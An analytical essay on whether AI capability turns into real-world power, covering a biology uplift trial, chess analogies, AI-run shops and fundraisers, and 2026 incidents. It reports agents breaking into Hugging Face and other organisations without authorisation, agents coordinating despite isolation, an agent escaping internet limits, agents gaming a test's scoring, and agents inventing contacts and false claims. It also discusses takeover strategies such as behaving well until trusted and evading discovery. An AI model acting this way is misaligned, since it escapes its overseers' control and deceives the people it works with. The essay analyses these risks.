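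Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, one more in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed the order. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because the tasks proved so hard, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

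Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped modestly. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and reached almost every intermediate step more often. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a huge benefit from these models unlikely.

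Both groups of novices named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Much of the work depended on things that are easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. The models also made mistakes that a beginner couldn't recognize, though an expert might have caught many of them.

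The trial is therefore good evidence of a gap between answering questions about biology and helping a beginner do laboratory work, since these models already outscored experts on some written biology tests. But developers have released several generations of stronger models since August 2025, and people have had more practice using such models. Nobody has published a comparable trial with the newer models, so we can't assume that the gap is still as wide.

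The study also tested only one route, which relied on novices. Hong and colleagues didn't ask them to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But an AI with money could try to hire experienced technicians instead. The obstacle would then be getting professionals to do the work without asking what it was for, which depends more on trust and checks than on manual skill.

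### Games with rules and conflicts without them

Leela can't recover its missing rook, but in an open conflict a clever player would try that first. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* lists features of real conflict that favour the more intelligent side, including secret information, new technology and betrayal. Betrayal is impossible in chess because the pieces can't change sides, but most of the soldiers who came to arrest Cortés ended up fighting for him.

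An AI could also choose when to act. Chess players have to move when it is their turn, and the stronger player starts an odds game at the greatest disadvantage. An AI in a hopeless position could behave well for years while people gave it more access and authority, and act only once its handicap had shrunk. So even if we knew how large a material disadvantage skill can overcome, we couldn't tell whether an AI could win without also knowing what resources it would have when it acted.

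However, an AI's handicap in the real world may be far larger than any in these games. Leela without a queen still has 30 points of material to its opponent's 39, by the usual count. An AI with an internet connection and no money is much closer to a lone king, at least until it recruits people to help.

People can also refuse to engage. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants leave the conversation after two exchanges, and outside a paid study most people would not read 14 minutes of political argument from a stranger. They could block the sender. A company can disconnect a system, and a bank can insist on seeing a customer in person.

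People also do not need to win, since a draw would let them keep what they have. The players in Jerusalem scored only 29 percent of the points, but they avoided defeat in 13 of their 31 games, or 42 percent. Leela often lets an opponent who is ahead force a draw by repeating moves, and humanity would presumably be content with such a draw. But if many AI systems made separate attempts, humanity would need to avoid defeat every time.

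Refusing to play also gets harder as people come to rely on the system. It's easy to close a chat window, but a hospital that runs on an AI can't easily switch it off for a week just because somebody is suspicious. People also can't refuse unless they know that a contest is under way. The players in Jerusalem knew who their opponent was and could see every piece it had, while Hackenburg's participants didn't know whether they were talking to a machine.

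## What AI systems have managed to do in the real world

Since 2025, several groups have given AI systems money, accounts and open-ended jobs, and published the results. Customers and suppliers aren't bound by fixed rules and can walk away, so these trials resemble the situation in the modest-start claim more closely than any chess match does. Scores on difficult tests rose enormously over the same period. If power closely follows capability, later systems should have achieved much more than earlier ones from similar starting positions.

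### A refrigerator, a boutique and a café

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from that June, the model could search the web, keep notes, set prices, chat with customers and email wholesalers. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, stocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without the model's knowledge.

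Claudius, as Anthropic called the shopkeeper, quickly found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to help with dangerous substances. But it ran the business badly, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and gave discount codes to people who argued for them. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

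Claude could surely have explained why a shop shouldn't sell below cost, but it lacked the judgement to apply that knowledge every day for a month when customers wanted something from it. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes, and thinks better tools would have prevented many of the mistakes.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, from December 2025, describes a trial with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Greater capability may have given the model more power, but the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from better thinking, because nobody ran the new model with the old tools. Several other things had changed too. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions made it check costs and delivery times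 before quoting a price, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to profit from the metal cubes. The customers had also grown tired of haggling.

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. This is a problem for arguments like Karnofsky's that count copies of an AI as additional workers, because a copy that makes the same mistakes is a poor supervisor. Another agent, which had the separate job of designing clothes and other merchandise, helped more than the manager did.

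Even the improved Claudius was easy to fool. One employee, offering no evidence, persuaded it that many colleagues had voted for a particular name for the AI manager, and it ended up announcing that a member of staff was now chief executive. It was also ready to sign an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. Anthropic made it check with a person before paying for anything, so these mistakes did little damage.

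Andon Labs gave much greater resources to a later agent called Luna, which was also built on Claude. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000 and a company credit card to run a shop in San Francisco, which had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock and hired two people. Andon Labs told Business Insider that Luna needed help with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also failed to schedule anyone for opening day, but persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute.

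After five months, just over $60,000 of the money was left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much to run. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. But five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost twice the takings, so a competent human shopkeeper might have lost money too. Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager for comparison.

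In August 2026, Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Andon Labs prompted Luna to look for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna's authority over its staff therefore depended on Andon Labs, which legally employs them.

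Luna was still forgetful and lenient in July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5, a newer and more capable model. It recorded "no issue" when an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late. The leniency may have more to do with training than with a lack of intelligence, though. A founder of Andon Labs told reporters that more ruthless models had made more profit in other tests. A company that wanted a stricter manager could presumably train one.

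A café in Stockholm had similar trouble with an agent built on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent, though it had no body, arranged electricity, suppliers and permits for outdoor seating. Within about a month it had also spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 and taken in $5,700. Some of the spending was for setup, but the agent had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs, which also ran this trial, thinks earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model could consider at one time. A human manager who forgot the order would still have seen the gloves in the storeroom.

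### Raising money from strangers

The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives agents from competing companies a computer each, internet access and a shared chat, and sets them goals. Their first goal, in 2025, was to choose a charity and raise money for it. Tekofsky reports in *Season 1 Recap* that they raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another over 30 days, working about two hours a day. Four agents ran at a time, so they raised about $8 for each hour an agent worked.

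Part of the difficulty was access. Reddit suspended one agent for being a bot, and the Claude models declined to tick a box declaring that they weren't robots. Poor judgement was another difficulty, as when the most successful agent wrote an email thanking donors and then made up an address to send it to. The agents also had a lot of help from viewers, who could make suggestions in the chat and were the main source of donations.

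In 2026, AI Digest set a similar goal for newer models and kept people out of the chat. The agents built several websites, made a promotional video and wrote a quiz. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports 29 campaign pages and 17 donors, who gave $510. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, says less came in because fewer people were watching and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AI systems, which have no money to give. On one small blogging site for agents, a Claude model had written 187,270 of the 187,460 comments.

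Tekofsky warns against treating the two fundraisers as a controlled comparison, and the newer agents might well have raised more with the same human help. Still, the result is a clear example of capability and output rising while the effect on the world fell. The agents needed the attention and goodwill of people with money, which their 29 web pages didn't attract. More intelligence could have helped them notice that they were advertising to the wrong audience, but it couldn't have restored the event's novelty.

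The agents did better on other goals. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky's review of the project's first nine months, reports that they recruited 39 people for an experiment and gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week, with almost no help. But the experiment had no control group, so it could not have shown much. Later models also stayed on task longer than earlier ones. When the agents built an online museum, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 finished 18 exhibits and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 finished eight.

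Agents also set themselves back by making things up. One model, o3, invented a contact list of 93 people, and the others believed it and lost more than eight hours. Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to promote their projects, and most of the emails contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that didn't exist. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had made up many of the addresses too. AI Digest responded by telling agents not to email strangers uninvited. Agents with more self-control would have stayed free to email them, and agents that lied more skilfully might have too.

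### Higher scores and slower effects

These trials involved a few agents at a time, so they may miss effects that only appear across an economy. AI capability has risen much faster than most measures of its economic effects.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about half a percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent under the foundation's standard conditions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026.

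The share of US firms using AI, as measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from about 18 to about 22 percent over eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
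| Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| US firms using AI | about 18% | about 22%, eight months later |

The rows measure different things, so they won't necessarily move together. A benchmark score reflects only the best system and can jump on the day a company releases it. The adoption figure changes only when thousands of managers each make a decision, but those decisions directly affect budgets and jobs, while solving a benchmark puzzle does not.

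Software is a better test, because programmers took up AI early and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The speed-up formula gives one possible explanation. If coding had taken up about 36 percent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would make releases come 1.3 times as fast. The other 64 percent would be tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it, reviewing changes and agreeing that it is ready. That split is only an illustration, because the 2.8 figure comes from the top of the range, a 180 percent increase in activity, and more activity isn't the same as faster work. Some of the added code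 may also be worth less or belong to projects that nobody meant to release.

Downloads are limited because people have only so many hours to try new software. If every developer produces twice as many programs, the average program gets half as many downloads unless total downloads rise. The AI Village had a similar problem with donors, because an agent can make far more of something without creating more demand for it.

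In most firms, the bottleneck may be trust and reorganisation. A hospital or bank has to know who is responsible when a system gets something wrong, and it has to change how its staff work before a faster tool saves any time. Benchmark problems are also clearly stated and can be marked right or wrong, while much paid work consists of finding out what the problem is. A few years of experience could resolve the issues of trust and reorganisation, and more capable models might be able to work out what the problem is, so it is hard to predict how long the gap between benchmark results and practical use will last.

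Revenue suggests a faster pace. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, so customers evidently find its products useful. The 22 percent figure also doesn't measure how heavily firms use AI, because a bakery that wrote one advertisement with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

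AI may already be affecting young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but found no widespread job loss. Other causes could explain part of this difference. If AI is responsible, firms can evidently replace some beginners faster than they can raise their profits.

Revenue goes to AI companies rather than to their models. It makes Anthropic and OpenAI more powerful, but Claude's owners can withdraw any power it gives Claude. It also pays for the chips the next models will run on, which is the first part of the process Karnofsky described, though human shareholders still decide how to spend the money.

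### Handing over the laboratory

AI companies have delegated more work to AI than almost anyone else. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February.

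OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

These figures come from the companies that sell the product. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work those models led. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent check with a less favourable outcome. Agents received the research questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

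By both companies' accounts, people still make the final decisions. Anthropic's 26 percent covers work that people supervise, and OpenAI says its staff set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

AI systems can write a large share of a company's code without gaining a similar share of control, just as a typist can produce every letter that leaves an office without deciding what any of them says. But supervision gives people control only if they have the time and knowledge to reject bad work. The minister in the earlier example held all the authority, yet he signed whatever the prisoner drafted. If the amount of code grows several times faster than the number of people who can read it, each change will get less attention, or people will use other AI systems to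 check it. Gradual disempowerment would begin this way, although so far the companies are delegating work that they can take back.

### Access that nobody granted

In every case so far, people decided what AI agents could reach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported.

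The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its security filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

This is the strongest evidence in the record for the modest-start claim. The agents used skill to turn a narrow starting position into a wider one, much as Yudkowsky predicts, and they did so against Hugging Face, a technology company that presumably takes security more seriously than most. The limits people had set did not hold, although arguments that an AI can do only what people let it do assume that such limits will.

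They also worked together. METR, a research group that studies AI agents, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. This is an example of copies of an AI coordinating without instructions, which Karnofsky's critics could reasonably doubt would happen. But the agents belonged to one company and were working on the same test, so it is much weaker evidence about whether systems from rival companies would cooperate.

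METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. So they weren't trying to take control of anything larger, and the incident doesn't show how far they would have got if they had been. It is still worrying that such a small goal led to a serious break-in.

Breaking in was also only the first part of what a takeover would require. The agents still ran on OpenAI's computers and had no machines, money or legal standing of their own that would have outlasted a decision to switch them off. Hugging Face revealed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, which was soon enough to contain them but a week after they had finished.

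OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside security tests and some riskier training for several weeks.

In September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the training run and announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

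Companies can therefore still turn off their most advanced systems, and sometimes will, even when they lose a lot by doing so. This fits what Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor say about power, because the people who controlled the machines kept it even though the agents had outwitted the security around them. But a pause works only if somebody has noticed the agents and somebody controls the computers they run on. Companies also lose more by pausing as they delegate more work to agents. A laboratory whose models lead a quarter of its research loses much of that research when it stops using them, and its competitors may carry on.

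### Why the record is a weak guide to stronger systems

The shops and fundraisers show how agents fail when they are forgetful, gullible and eager to please. A far more capable system might have none of these faults, in which case Claudius's losses would be poor evidence of how it would perform. Someone who expects trust and demand to remain obstacles can point out that the 2026 fundraiser failed partly for other reasons, but a fundraiser with seventeen donors is not much evidence for either view.

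We also know only about the unauthorised actions that somebody detected. If any agent has gained access to a system unnoticed, the record makes people look better at catching agents than they are. There may be no such cases, since today's agents seem careless about covering their tracks over long periods. But the absence of reports is weak evidence that there are none, particularly when Anthropic took until July to disclose breaches that dated back to April.

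A more basic difficulty is that small improvements in reliability can cause sudden changes in performance on long tasks. Suppose an agent has to avoid discovery every day for 30 days, and its chance of success each day is independent of the other days.

| Chance of avoiding discovery each day | Chance of lasting 30 days | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | practically 0% |
| 99% | 74% | under 0.1% |
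| 99.9% | 97% | 48% |

People would catch nearly all agents of the first kind within a month. Agents of the next kind would usually last the month, and an observer who had seen only the first kind would have little warning of this. The results in the right-hand column favour the defenders, because a plan that has to wait two years for factories or for people's trust remains very risky even for an agent that is a hundred times harder to catch each day.

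The daily chance of discovery also depends on the people watching. Each incident of 2026 gave the companies something specific to repair, and they can use their own AI systems to look for the next intruder. The chance of discovery could rise or fall from one model to the next, depending on whether the companies' defences or the models improve faster. So far, nobody outside the companies has the figures to tell which is happening.
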